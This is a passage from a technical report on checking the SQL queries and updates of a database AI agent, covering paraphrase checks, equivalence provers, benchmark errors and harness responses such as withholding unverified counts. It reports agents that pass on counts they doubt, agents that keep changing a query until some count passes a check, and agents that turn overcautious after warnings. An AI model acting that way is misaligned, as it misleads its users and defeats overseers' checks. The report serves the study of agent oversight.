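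One way to keep the meaning fixed is to write the paraphrases from the correct SQL. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a method called SQL2NL does this and then checks the results automatically, with people reviewing a sample. This suits a benchmark, where the correct query is known. An overseer has only the agent's query, and a paraphrase written from that would probably read "customers whose last order was before 1 January 2025". The agent would pass the check because the paraphrase would contain the same mistake as its query.

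A reworded request can keep its meaning but be harder to understand. In *SQLMorph*, Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary names in questions or schemas with abbreviations, such as "WtTp" for "WaterTemperature". This reduced the accuracy of text-to-SQL systems by up to 17%, in tests that mainly used GPT-4o. If the harness reworded a request this way, many failures would come from the follow-up.

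Software can filter out some poor paraphrases. *SPENCE* (2026) uses paraphrases to detect whether models have already seen a benchmark's questions. It generated them with GPT-5.0 and applied a cutoff on a similarity score. But the two versions of the shop's request share most of their words and differ only for people with no orders, so a similarity score could easily miss the difference.

For important requests, a person should check the rewordings for added assumptions before the harness uses them. That person needs a clear idea of what the manager wants, but not access to the data. In one of MRSQLGen's examples, a rule turns "Return the second page of results" into a request for rows 11 to 20, sorted by time. This assumes ten results per page, although the user specified neither the page size nor the order.

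### Better agents leave fewer errors to find

The main model in the MRSQLGen study was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the other models in the study are also old. SQLHD's tests included GPT-3.5. No later study seems to have repeated either test on current models, so the published precision and recall may not apply to them.

Even if a detector worked just as well on a newer agent, its alarms would become less reliable as errors became rarer. In the BIRD example, MRSQLGen raised 121 false alarms for 600 correct queries, or about one in five. Suppose a better agent gets 50 of 1,000 queries wrong. At the same rates, the detector would catch about 35 of those errors and raise around 190 false alarms, so precision would fall from 70% to about 15%.

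Newer models may also be more likely to repeat the same query when a request is reworded. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 1.5 query structures per question, which suggests that it often writes the same query for a plain paraphrase. If that query is wrong, a check that the two answers are equal will still pass. Requests that should produce a different answer, such as a complement, give the model less opportunity to repeat the query.

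Even a system that interprets questions poorly can answer paraphrases consistently. *GLARE* (2026) tested a small language model that translates questions into SQL and a much simpler program that looks for fixed patterns in the text. The language model gave consistent results for 94.1% of paraphrases. The simpler program did so for 95.0%, partly because it ignored much of the sentence. But when the questions contained spelling mistakes, the language model produced the expected result 79.6% of the time and the simpler program only 48.7%.

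## Comparing two queries by proof

Rewording a request gives the harness a second query, which it then has to run on the hidden data. An equivalence prover can compare the two queries without running them. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a prover that needs only the queries, the schema, the constraints on the data and a maximum table size. It searches for a counterexample, a small invented database on which the two queries give different results. The overseer could run the prover on a laptop with no connection to the shop.

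The constraints rule out databases that cannot exist. If the schema requires every customer number to be unique, for example, the prover cannot return a counterexample in which two customers share a number.

SQL equivalence is undecidable, which means no program can correctly determine whether two queries are equivalent for every possible pair. If two queries differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually find one on which they return different results. If they are equivalent, the search will run forever without proving it.

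Tools therefore tend either to look for a proof that two queries are equal or to search for a counterexample, a database on which they differ. SQLSolver, the prover that Argus uses to check its pairs, tries to prove that two queries are equal on databases of any size, but they may still be equal if it fails. VeriEQL, Polygon and SQLution search for a counterexample up to a chosen table size, so they can miss one that requires a larger database.

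### A table with one unknown row

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a table with at most one row and a column of whole numbers called id. One query selects the rows where id is greater than 1, and the other selects those where id is greater than 2.

Instead of trying values for id one by one, the tool calls the unknown value x and writes down three conditions:

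- The first query returns x if x > 1, and otherwise returns nothing.
- The second query returns x if x > 2, and otherwise returns nothing.
- The two results differ.

It passes these to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver finds x = 2, so the counterexample database is a table with one row whose id is 2. If no value had worked, the queries would have been equal on every table with at most one row.

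The shop's queries work the same way. Let d be one customer's last order date, which may be NULL. The agent's query returns the customer if d is before 1 January 2025, and the corrected query also returns the customer if d is NULL. The results can differ only if d is NULL, so the solver returns one customer with no order date.

The number of conditions grows with the number of rows and joins. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one pair of queries from Spider, the older way of writing the conditions takes 2,916 symbols for one-row tables and 18,001 for tables of up to three rows.

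*Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) keeps the conditions short by checking only some of the possible databases at a time. It might first check only databases in which the first customer matches the second contact and no other pair matches. If the two queries return the same result on all of those, it tries another group. Polygon took a median of 0.1 seconds to show that two queries differ.

### Counting the copies of each row

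Another way to describe a query is as a function that gives each row's multiplicity, the number of times the row appears in the result. SQLSolver and Ding and colleagues' tool, SQLution, both use this method. Let customers(t) be the number of copies of row t in the customer table, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The agent's query is then

f(t) = customers(t) × [last_order < '2025-01-01']

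and the corrected one is

g(t) = customers(t) × [last_order < '2025-01-01' OR last_order IS NULL]

The queries are equal if f(t) = g(t) for every possible row. For a single customer with no order date, f(t) is 0 and g(t) is 1, so the queries are not equal.

Multiplicities also reveal duplicates. In Ding and colleagues' example, one query lists the hotels with fewer than four stars and then appends the hotels that cost less than 500. The other query lists only the first group. A three-star hotel that costs 400 appears twice in the first result and once in the second. SQLution's formula for this comparison has 26 symbols, compared with 179 for the older method.

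The same notation can be used to prove that two queries are equal. For example, suppose one query selects students whose age is over 18 and another selects those for whom age + 4 is over 22. The two conditions have the same value for any age, so the queries are equal however many students there are.

The proof gets harder if the queries return only some of the columns. Several rows can then produce the same output, and the function has to add up their multiplicities. Since a table can have any number of rows, the sum has no fixed length. SQLSolver approximates the sum in a way that can prove two queries equal but can't prove them different. SQLution limits the number of distinct rows in each table, which makes the sum finite and lets the solver find counterexamples.

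SQLution's limit applies to distinct rows, so it can use a table that contains the same row twice even when the limit is one. Such a table is enough to show that a query with DISTINCT differs from the same query without it. VeriEQL and Polygon would need a limit of two to show this.

### How many differences the tools find

Ding and colleagues tested SQLution on 997 pairs of queries. Each pair contained a reference query from Spider and a language model's query for the same question. SQLution could process all 997 pairs, of which 271 were unequal. The table shows how many unequal pairs each tool identified as the size limit increased.

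| Tool | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLution | 191 | 257 | 265 | 269 |
| Polygon | 105 | 138 | 140 | 140 |
| VeriEQL | 70 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

SQLution found the last two differences at a limit of ten. Most of its lead comes from supporting more SQL features, though it still can't handle window functions. Ding and colleagues left out 37 pairs whose results depend on how the database breaks ties.

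Small databases are usually enough to show that two queries differ, but some differences appear only with more rows. Suppose one query selects customers with more than three orders and another selects those with three or more. Their results differ only when a customer has exactly three orders, so a search limited to two rows per table would miss the difference.

A prover also relies on its own description of SQL, which may not match the database software. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) gives an example with two queries that compute the average age of employees aged 20 and 21. One uses the built-in average, and the other divides the sum of the ages by their count. In PostgreSQL the first returns 20.5 and the second returns 20, because the division drops the fraction. In MySQL both return 20.5. VeriEQL reports that the two queries are equal, which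 is right for MySQL but wrong for PostgreSQL.

An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, fills small tables with invented values and runs both queries on the real database software. For a column of whole numbers, it picks from 0, 1 and NULL, plus any numbers in the queries and their neighbours, so if a query mentions age 20, it also tries 19 and 21. An overseer who can't see the data could use it by installing the same database software and creating empty tables from the schema. SQLWitness can't prove that two queries are equal, but it takes only 0.12 seconds per pair on average.

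The next table shows the share of unequal pairs from Spider and BIRD that each tool identified, grouped by what caused the difference.

| Cause of the difference | Pairs | SQLWitness | VeriEQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 266 | 95.9% | 58.6% |
| NULL | 180 | 96.7% | 48.9% |
| Text values | 51 | 88.2% | 13.7% |
| Ties and other arbitrary choices | 16 | 31.2% | 75.0% |

These percentages cover only query pairs that at least one tool could tell apart, so all the tools may miss more differences than the table suggests. The shop's mistake involves NULL, and VeriEQL found fewer than half the differences in that category, but a query as simple as the agent's should be among the easy cases.

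VeriEQL sometimes misses a difference between queries without warning. For example, it treats the condition `name = 'a'` as equal to `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. Ding and colleagues also mention that such tools return "equivalent" by default when they run out of time. An overseer should read that result as "no difference found" and check whether the search finished.

Tools can also return a counterexample that does not hold on the real software. In An and Rigger's tests, this happened for 0.6% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the prover, mostly because of ties. *Logos* (Ke, Li and Li, 2026) gives the example of a query for 20 users, in no specified order, when 21 qualify. The database may leave out any one of the 21, so the query has 21 correct results, and two equal queries can return different ones. The paper's prover, also called Logos, compares the complete sets of permitted results instead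 of a single result from each query.

It makes sense for the overseer to search for a counterexample first, since that takes little time, and to confirm any it finds by running both queries on it in the shop's own database software. If the search finds nothing, the overseer can try for a proof. A pair that neither method settles has not passed the check.

### When the reference query is wrong

Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually mark a query as correct if it returns the same rows as a reference query on one test database, so a wrong query can pass by luck. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt, an extension of VeriEQL, to look for databases on which the two queries return different rows. They used it to test ten leading systems on the 1,533 development questions in BIRD.

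All ten systems lost between 10 and 14 percentage points. The table shows the four that scored highest on the official test.

| System | Official test | After SpotIt | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1st to 4th |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | Second to first |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | Third to sixth |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | Fourth to second |

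For the original leader, that means 207 queries gave the same result as the reference on the test database but a different result on another. SpotIt took less than 4 seconds on average to find a counterexample, and it supported 94% to 97% of the pairs. On Spider 2.0, which has more complex queries, it supported only 61% of the pairs from one system and 51% from another. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions.

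The lower scores came partly from errors in the reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test, but SpotIt found that every one of their queries differed from the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand. The reference was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

One of the faulty references was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The values "-" and "+-" both count as normal, so its author tried to exclude both with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the query excludes only the patients with "-". On the test database, the faulty query still returned the same date of birth as a system's correct query.

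In one ambiguous case, the question was how many male patients had tests in certain years and a particular diagnosis. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients. Both returned 2 on the test database, but their results would differ on a database where a matching patient had two examinations.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of benchmark questions by SQL experts working with an AI agent. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. These rates include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. One reference query swapped longitude and latitude, and another answered a question about grades 1 to 12 using a column that also counted kindergarten. The Spider team has since updated its reference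 queries.

Jin and colleagues then corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to first.

These errors affect some of the results in earlier sections. Some answers that Dutta and Moharir counted as wrong on BIRD Mini-Dev may have been right, and some of MRSQLGen's false alarms on BIRD may have been real differences between a correct request and a faulty reference.

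### Where to get a second query

An overseer has no reference query, so the second query has to come from another agent, a reworded request or a person.

*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) gets both queries from a language model. One prompt asks for an ordinary query and the other for one that is easy to understand. The system then tries to prove the two equal in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Gadgil and colleagues consider agreement strong evidence that both queries are correct, because two wrong queries would agree only if they were wrong in exactly the same way. Their main experiments measure how many pairs the system can settle, which does not test this claim.

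That coincidence would not be surprising in the shop. The condition `last_order < '2025-01-01'` is short, fast and easy to read, so it could be the answer to both prompts, and agents often share mistakes anyway. A proof would then show that the two queries select the same customers from every table the schema and constraints allow. That is a stronger result than finding the same end state, which might be due only to the data the shop has today, but it would not show that either query does what the manager wants.

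Reworded requests can make better use of a prover. Suppose the same agent also answers the question "Who has ordered since 1 January 2025?" with the condition `last_order >= '2025-01-01'`. Call its two queries A and B. Together they should return every customer once, so the prover can compare the whole table with the results of A and B combined. For a customer with no order date, it finds

customers(t) = 1, but A(t) + B(t) = 0 + 0 = 0

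This is the complement relation from the previous section, without the counts. The prover uses only the agent's queries to find the group the agent forgot, and the comparison uses none of the privacy allowance.

SeQLean can also prove that one query's result always contains another's. Every customer who has not ordered since 1 January 2024 should also be among those who have not ordered since 1 January 2025, whatever the table contains. As with the counts, the agent would pass this check because it leaves the same people out of both results.

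A person who knows what the manager wants can write a query from the request and the schema alone. If that query differs from the agent's, the overseer should not assume the person's is right, given the error rates in the benchmarks.

### Facts that the schema leaves out

Two correct queries can differ on databases that the schema allows but the owner would never have. Suppose the agent finds customers with no order since 1 January 2025 by checking the last_order column, including customers with no date, while a second agent searches the orders table. The queries are equivalent only if last_order always matches the customer's latest order in that table. Without this rule, a prover could return a counterexample in which a customer ordered last week but last_order still shows an old date.

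In SeQLean, the data's owner can state such facts as hypotheses. Most provers accept only a fixed list of constraint types, such as unique keys and columns without NULLs, but a SeQLean hypothesis can be any statement about the tables that Lean can express. For example, the owner could state that every order's total equals its quantity times its price. The system lists the hypotheses as assumptions of the proof and can report which ones the proof needs.

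The proof applies to the real database only if its hypotheses are true there. The harness can test many of them where the data is stored. Here it would count the customers whose last_order differs from their latest order, treating two missing dates as equal. The count should be zero. If it isn't, the table contains an error, and the two queries may give different answers on the shop's data.

Even with the right hypotheses, SeQLean often cannot determine whether two queries are equal. It succeeded on 112 of 397 pairs in a set from the query optimizer Calcite, nearly all of them equal, and on 42 of 64 in a collection from earlier papers. It also ignores duplicate rows, which is harmless if the queries return unique customer numbers but not if they return only names.

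### Turning a counterexample into a question

In the shop, a second agent writes the query that includes customers with no order date. The prover compares it with the first agent's query and returns this table:

| customer_id | last_order | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NULL | not selected | selected |

The harness can ask the overseer about this case: "A customer opened an account and has never ordered. Is this customer lapsed?" "Yes" rules out the first query, and "no" rules out the second. The overseer doesn't need to read SQL to answer, and can pass the question on to the manager if the manager's wishes are unclear.

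The solver generated this customer, so nobody has to see a real one. The generated row still needs some care, because it can contain values from the queries, and a query might include a real person's name.

If the owner allows counts, the harness can also report that 800 real customers have no order date, so the overseer knows how many customers the answer affects. If the count were zero, the difference between the queries wouldn't matter yet, but it could as soon as someone opened an account without buying anything.

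*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) uses the same idea to collect correct queries for training. Its system, APEL, has a language model propose several queries for a request and estimates how likely each is to be right. APEL then asks people what the result should be on small, carefully chosen inputs, because choosing between the queries directly can be difficult even for expert programmers.

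With several candidate queries, one small database can separate all of them. Polygon can search for a database that splits a list of queries into groups, with the same result inside each group and different results between groups. Suppose four agents also disagree about whether an order on 1 January 2025 itself makes a customer active. Two invented customers are enough to separate their queries:

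| Condition | Never ordered | Last order on 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | no | no |
| Before 1 January, or no date | yes | no |
| On or before 1 January | no | yes |
| On or before 1 January, or no date | yes | yes |

Each row of answers is different, so two yes-or-no questions identify the matching query. With k such questions, at most 2ᵏ queries can be separated. On test cases with 100 queries each, SQLution's median time for this kind of task was 95 milliseconds, compared with 13.4 seconds for Polygon.

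Some counterexamples need more explanation than a customer with no orders. In one of Polygon's examples, Alice and Bob share an email address, and a faulty query that matches people by email counts Bob's only contact twice. A person who sees the three small tables and the result "2 contacts" can recognise the error, but a question about Bob alone would not make sense.

The answer settles only the case in the question. The chosen query may still be wrong about other cases, such as customers who cancelled their only order, if all the candidates treated them the same way. The overseer can ask for another query and compare again, but comparing queries reveals only the cases where they disagree.

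### Comparing two updates

Equivalence provers compare queries that return rows, whereas the shop's agent wrote an UPDATE. The harness can rewrite an UPDATE as a SELECT that returns the table as it would look afterwards. Niu, Arab and colleagues (2017), in *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment*, do this to investigate past changes to a database. In their example, a withdrawal of 70 from Alice's account becomes a SELECT that returns her balance minus 70 and everyone else's balance unchanged. The shop's UPDATE becomes:

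```
SELECT customer_id, last_order,
       CASE WHEN last_order < '2025-01-01'
            THEN 'lapsed' ELSE status END AS status
FROM customers;
```

If the condition is unknown, CASE uses the ELSE value, just as an UPDATE leaves the row unchanged. The prover can compare this SELECT with the one for the second agent's UPDATE. The prover will again return a customer with no order date, but the customer's status must be something other than "lapsed", since otherwise both updates would produce the same table.

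For a DELETE, the matching SELECT returns the rows that remain. Its condition has to be `(p) IS NOT TRUE`, where `p` is the condition of the DELETE. `NOT p` would wrongly drop the rows for which `p` is unknown.

When a job has several statements, each one works on the table that the previous one left, so the harness can replace the table name in the next query with the first SELECT. If the agent marks customers as lapsed and then adds them to a mailing list, the query for the mailing list reads from the SELECT above instead of from the customer table. *Reenactment for Read-Committed Snapshot Isolation* (2016) includes a theorem that a query built in this general way is equivalent to the whole transaction, even when other transactions run at the same time. But the query grows with every statement, and provers work less well on long queries. The query also leaves out triggers and emails.

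A program that can run its updates any number of times has no fixed list of statements to combine. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017) presents a tool called Mediator for comparing two such programs, even if they store their data in different tables. In one example, the old program keeps subscribers and their filters in one table, while the new program keeps them in two. Mediator looks for an invariant, a statement about the two databases that stays true throughout. Here, joining the two new tables must give the old one. The proof has two parts:

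1. If the invariant holds before both programs make the same kind of update, it also holds afterwards.
2. Whenever the invariant holds, matching queries in the two programs give the same answers.

If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after any number of updates, so the programs always give the same answers. He and colleagues say that Mediator supports a small range of SQL. An agent may also choose each statement after reading the last result, so there is no complete program to analyse in advance. For long jobs, running both versions on branches and comparing the end states will usually be more practical.

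### Can a language model judge instead?

A language model is an attractive substitute for a prover because it accepts any SQL feature and always gives an answer. But according to *SQLGovernor* (2025), models used this way are less accurate on complex queries and lean towards calling queries equivalent. For an overseer, a false "equivalent" is more harmful than a false "not equivalent" because it hides a mistake.

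In *LLM-SQL-Solver*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models often detect the similar structure of two queries but miss small differences. They tried to correct this by asking the model to work out both queries' results on a small database, then change the database and check whether the results differ. This improved the judgments of the models they tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old.

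In one of their examples, which resembles the shop's mistake, ChatGPT spotted the difference between two queries that look for parts whose stock equals the number of deliveries before a certain date. If a part has no stock and no deliveries, one query correctly returns it because 0 equals 0. The other query first makes a list of delivery counts, and it leaves the part out because parts with no deliveries aren't on the list.

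Zhao and colleagues also ask models about a looser equivalence, in which two queries only have to give the user the same practical information. They count the two parts queries as equivalent by this standard. One of the examples they give the model even treats a player's country of birth and city of birth as equivalent. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a similar standard for business applications, where they think rejecting a useful query may be worse than accepting one with a minor flaw. An overseer who asked a model to judge by either standard might never learn about the 800 customers.

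Newer models are probably much better at this. An and Rigger used Claude Fable 5 to label what caused the difference between unequal queries, and its labels matched theirs on all 50 randomly sampled pairs. That task is easier, though, because the model had a counterexample.

A model is safer when a program checks its work. If the model claims that two queries differ, it can supply a small database on which they should return different results, and the harness can run both to check. If it claims that they are equivalent, it can write a proof for a program to check. Logos does this with Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It settled 86.9% of 389 query pairs, compared with 64.0% for SQLSolver. On pairs where row order matters, it settled 73.1%, and the best other tool settled 41.3%.

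SeQLean gained less from its model, which added three proofs and seven counterexamples to those its ordinary search had found. A checked proof can also rest on a faulty description of SQL. SeQLean's search returned 15 counterexamples for the Calcite pairs, and Gadgil and colleagues discarded all of them because they came from errors in the system's description of SQL. The overseer should run a counterexample on the real database software before asking anyone about it.

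## What to do when a check fails

In the earlier example with the misspelled date filter, the shop's agent asked an API for a count of Polish customers and received 1,000 instead of 300. The count identity exposes the mistake, but the agent still has the wrong number. The harness can respond in several ways.

| Response | What happens to the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Warn | The agent sees it with a note that the count failed a check |
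| Allow abstention | The agent's instructions also permit the answer "cannot be determined" |
| Withhold | The harness removes it and blocks any answer that uses it |
| Repair | The harness tries to obtain the right count another way |
| Ask a person | The overseer sees the mismatch and decides |

### An experiment with faulty counts

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares most of these responses. Its system, SilentGuard, applies the count identity while an agent works. In each of 36 tasks, the agent had to find how many of 400 invented catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server returned only counts, so the agent could not read the records.

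The researchers built six faults into the server. It could drop the last condition, ignore a field, join conditions with OR instead of AND, ignore NOT, add 1 to the count, or cap the count at 5. Every response looked successful, and repeating a request gave the same number. Seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did each task twice under each fault and twice without one.

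SilentGuard works as follows:

1. After each count, the harness tests the identity with each condition in last place.
2. If the test fails, the harness sends the request once more.
3. If the test fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the agent that it could not verify the count.
4. If the agent answers with an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

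The table gives averages over the seven models. The last column covers runs without a fault.

| Response | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholding (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
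| Automatic repair | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

Permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding kept that share at or below 4% for every model. Telling agents to be cautious and allowing them to abstain, without running the check, left 73.3% of answers wrong.

Withholding answers when a check failed reduced wrong answers mostly by leaving questions unanswered, and correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the server that ignored NOT. The agents rarely needed NOT, so their counts were usually right, but the check's own queries used it and failed. A broken identity shows that the server mishandled a query, but not necessarily the agent's.

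### Agents report numbers they doubt

Another language model also judged each count. When it was given the check's results, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the fault-free ones. The agent reported the number anyway in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged.

| | Judge only advises | Harness blocks what the judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the check's results | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
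| Judge sees the check's results | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Blocking worked far better than advice when combined with the check, but achieved little without it because a silently wrong count looks like any other count. The judge was also slow. A faulty run took 47 seconds with the judge advising, 19 with SilentGuard and 9 with no guard.

The agents had noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in 14 models. Agents repeated a plausible wrong answer planted in web search results 68.0% of the time on average. Some questioned the result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one.

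It also matters whether the agent can still see a count that failed the check. One version of the harness accepted only verified counts but left failed ones visible, and 8.8% of its answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent kept changing its query until a different count passed, then reported that one.

Three more capable models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, differed in how they handled warnings. The table shows their wrong answers under faults.

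| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol but useless for Luna, so an overseer who relied on warnings would have to retest them with every new model. Warnings also made these models too cautious, and their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 71.8%. Accuracy on these tasks fell to 20.4% when the models had to run the check themselves, and was 98.1% with SilentGuard.

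### When a warning helps

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports more success with warnings. Its system learns patterns from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a pattern, the system attaches a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, these notes raised the share of faulty tasks that four models completed from 10.9% to 28.1%.

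The list of tools seems to be what helped. In a separate test, notes without the list did no better than no notes, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. SilentGuard's experiment had a similar result. When warnings also named other tools, 37.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 70.1% for plain warnings, but only 9.8% of the answers after warnings that named tools were correct.

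A learned pattern can be wrong, unlike a rule of arithmetic. If every order total so far has been positive, for example, the first refund will break the pattern. SilentGuard estimates a learned check's false-alarm rate as

1 / (n + 2)

where n is the number of fault-free examples in which the pattern held. The harness withholds the result if this estimate is at most 1%, and otherwise only warns. After 50 positive order totals, the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9%, so a negative total triggers a warning. After 98 it is exactly 1%, and the harness withholds the result.

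There is little evidence for preferring warnings here. In SilentGuard's ToolMaze runs, no pattern had more than 52 supporting examples, so the harness always warned. When the researchers made it withhold instead, task success was only slightly lower, at 32.1% rather than 33.5%.

Learned checks also miss many faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their check on faults modelled on real incidents, and it detected about 46% of them. It caught most impossible values but only 6 of 27 errors hidden in plausible text.

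### Risk against coverage

A system that never answers is never wrong, so counting wrong answers alone would favour silence. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of tasks that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the general definitions:

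coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]

Here f(x) is the system's answer to task x, y is the right answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

SilentGuard combines its faulty and fault-free runs to estimate both measures at different fault rates. The table applies its estimates for a 25% fault rate to 1,000 tasks.

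| Response | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 24.6% | 221 | 679 |
| Withholding | 67% | 3.3% | 22 | 648 |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% | 31 | 769 |

Withholding prevents about 200 wrong answers and loses about 30 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs λ. On the faulty runs, no guard and withholding come out equal when

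16.4 − 74.0λ = 2.4 − 1.7λ

which gives λ ≈ 0.2. Withholding is therefore better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. A shop that emails customers on the basis of the count would easily meet that condition.

### New faults and false repairs

Automatic repair looks best in that table, but the researchers had designed it for those faults. Once the method was final, they wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Each fault affected 36 counts.

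| Fault | Check failed | Wrong, no guard | Wrong, withholding | Wrong, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search also matches related word forms | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| NOT leaves out empty values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the database does not respond | 36 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Records with several tags count twice | 15 | 36 | 21 | 36 |
| Paging skips records that tie in the sort order | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
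| An index has lost some records | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 216 counts | 122 | 132 | 53 | 102 |

Withholding counts that failed the check reduced the share of wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but also reduced the share of correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong counts had passed the check.

Automatic repair recalculates a failed count a different way and accepts the new number if it passes its own check. It let through the same 53 errors and added 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified. When part of the database did not respond, repair raised the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34. A user could not have told these from correct repairs.

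Two of the new faults never set off the check, although the one involving NOT also left every count correct. Two faults from the original design also keep the identity true. In one, the server matches only the start of a value, so a search for "lapsed" would also count customers marked "lapsed-2024". In the other, the server gives false answers that are consistent with one another, and even the full check exposed at most 2.8% of its answers.

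SilentGuard can also withhold a correct count, because its identity has no term for unknown values. A harness for databases with NULLs therefore needs the full partition check.

Lists were harder than counts. On new faults, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%.

Repairing a query can also replace one error with another. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses corrections people have already confirmed on the same database, after testing whether each one applies. On 1,785 queries, the system fixed 261 wrong ones and broke 18 correct ones. Without confirmed corrections to reuse, the gains can be much smaller. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to review its own queries once. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model stated at least 90%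 confidence in 99% of the revised queries. A harness should rerun every check on any repaired query and tell the overseer about the change.

### Rejecting a step before it runs

If the API publishes a list of valid filter names, the harness can catch a misspelled one before it sends the request. The agent then gets an error instead of a wrong number, and can correct the name. SilentGuard tested this on nine public research APIs, giving agents documentation with one wrong filter name.

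| Response | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Check of filter names alone | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| SilentGuard, including the name check | 21.3% | 69.5% |

Here the agents recovered instead of abstaining, entirely because of the simple name check. That check can't catch a badly formatted value in a valid filter, such as a date with the day first. In a test of that mistake, agents with only the name check got every answer wrong. SilentGuard also changes the filter's value to see whether the count changes. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

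*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach for agents that analyse data. Its system, RADAR, records what the agent has observed about each table and compares each new operation with those records. For example, an agent might filter customers by `country = 'Poland'` when the column contains codes such as PL and DE. Without a check, the query would run and return nothing. If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, it rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If it has only a preview, it lets the query run, because "Poland" might appear further down.

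RADAR also prompts the agent for a matching condition when it joins two tables without one. In one case, another agent tried to place two top-five rankings side by side and produced 25 rows, one for every combination. RADAR checks that a final answer has the declared type before accepting it. An empty result may be correct, so RADAR only points out possible causes and lets the agent decide what to do. RADAR can repair SQL that fails to run, but it rejects any repair that changes the data sources.

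Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for an earlier agent, DS-STAR. RADAR also left fewer tasks without a result (24, compared with 84), so it did not avoid errors by refusing to answer. The two systems differ in other ways, including how they find relevant files, but RADAR made 377 silent errors with its checks, feedback and repairs turned off, so those features seem to prevent about 88.

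Most of the improvement came from agents making fewer errors when they combined and transformed data. These errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, while errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR would probably not have stopped the shop's UPDATE, because nothing in the table conflicts with the condition `last_order < '2025-01-01'`.

### A failed check on a write

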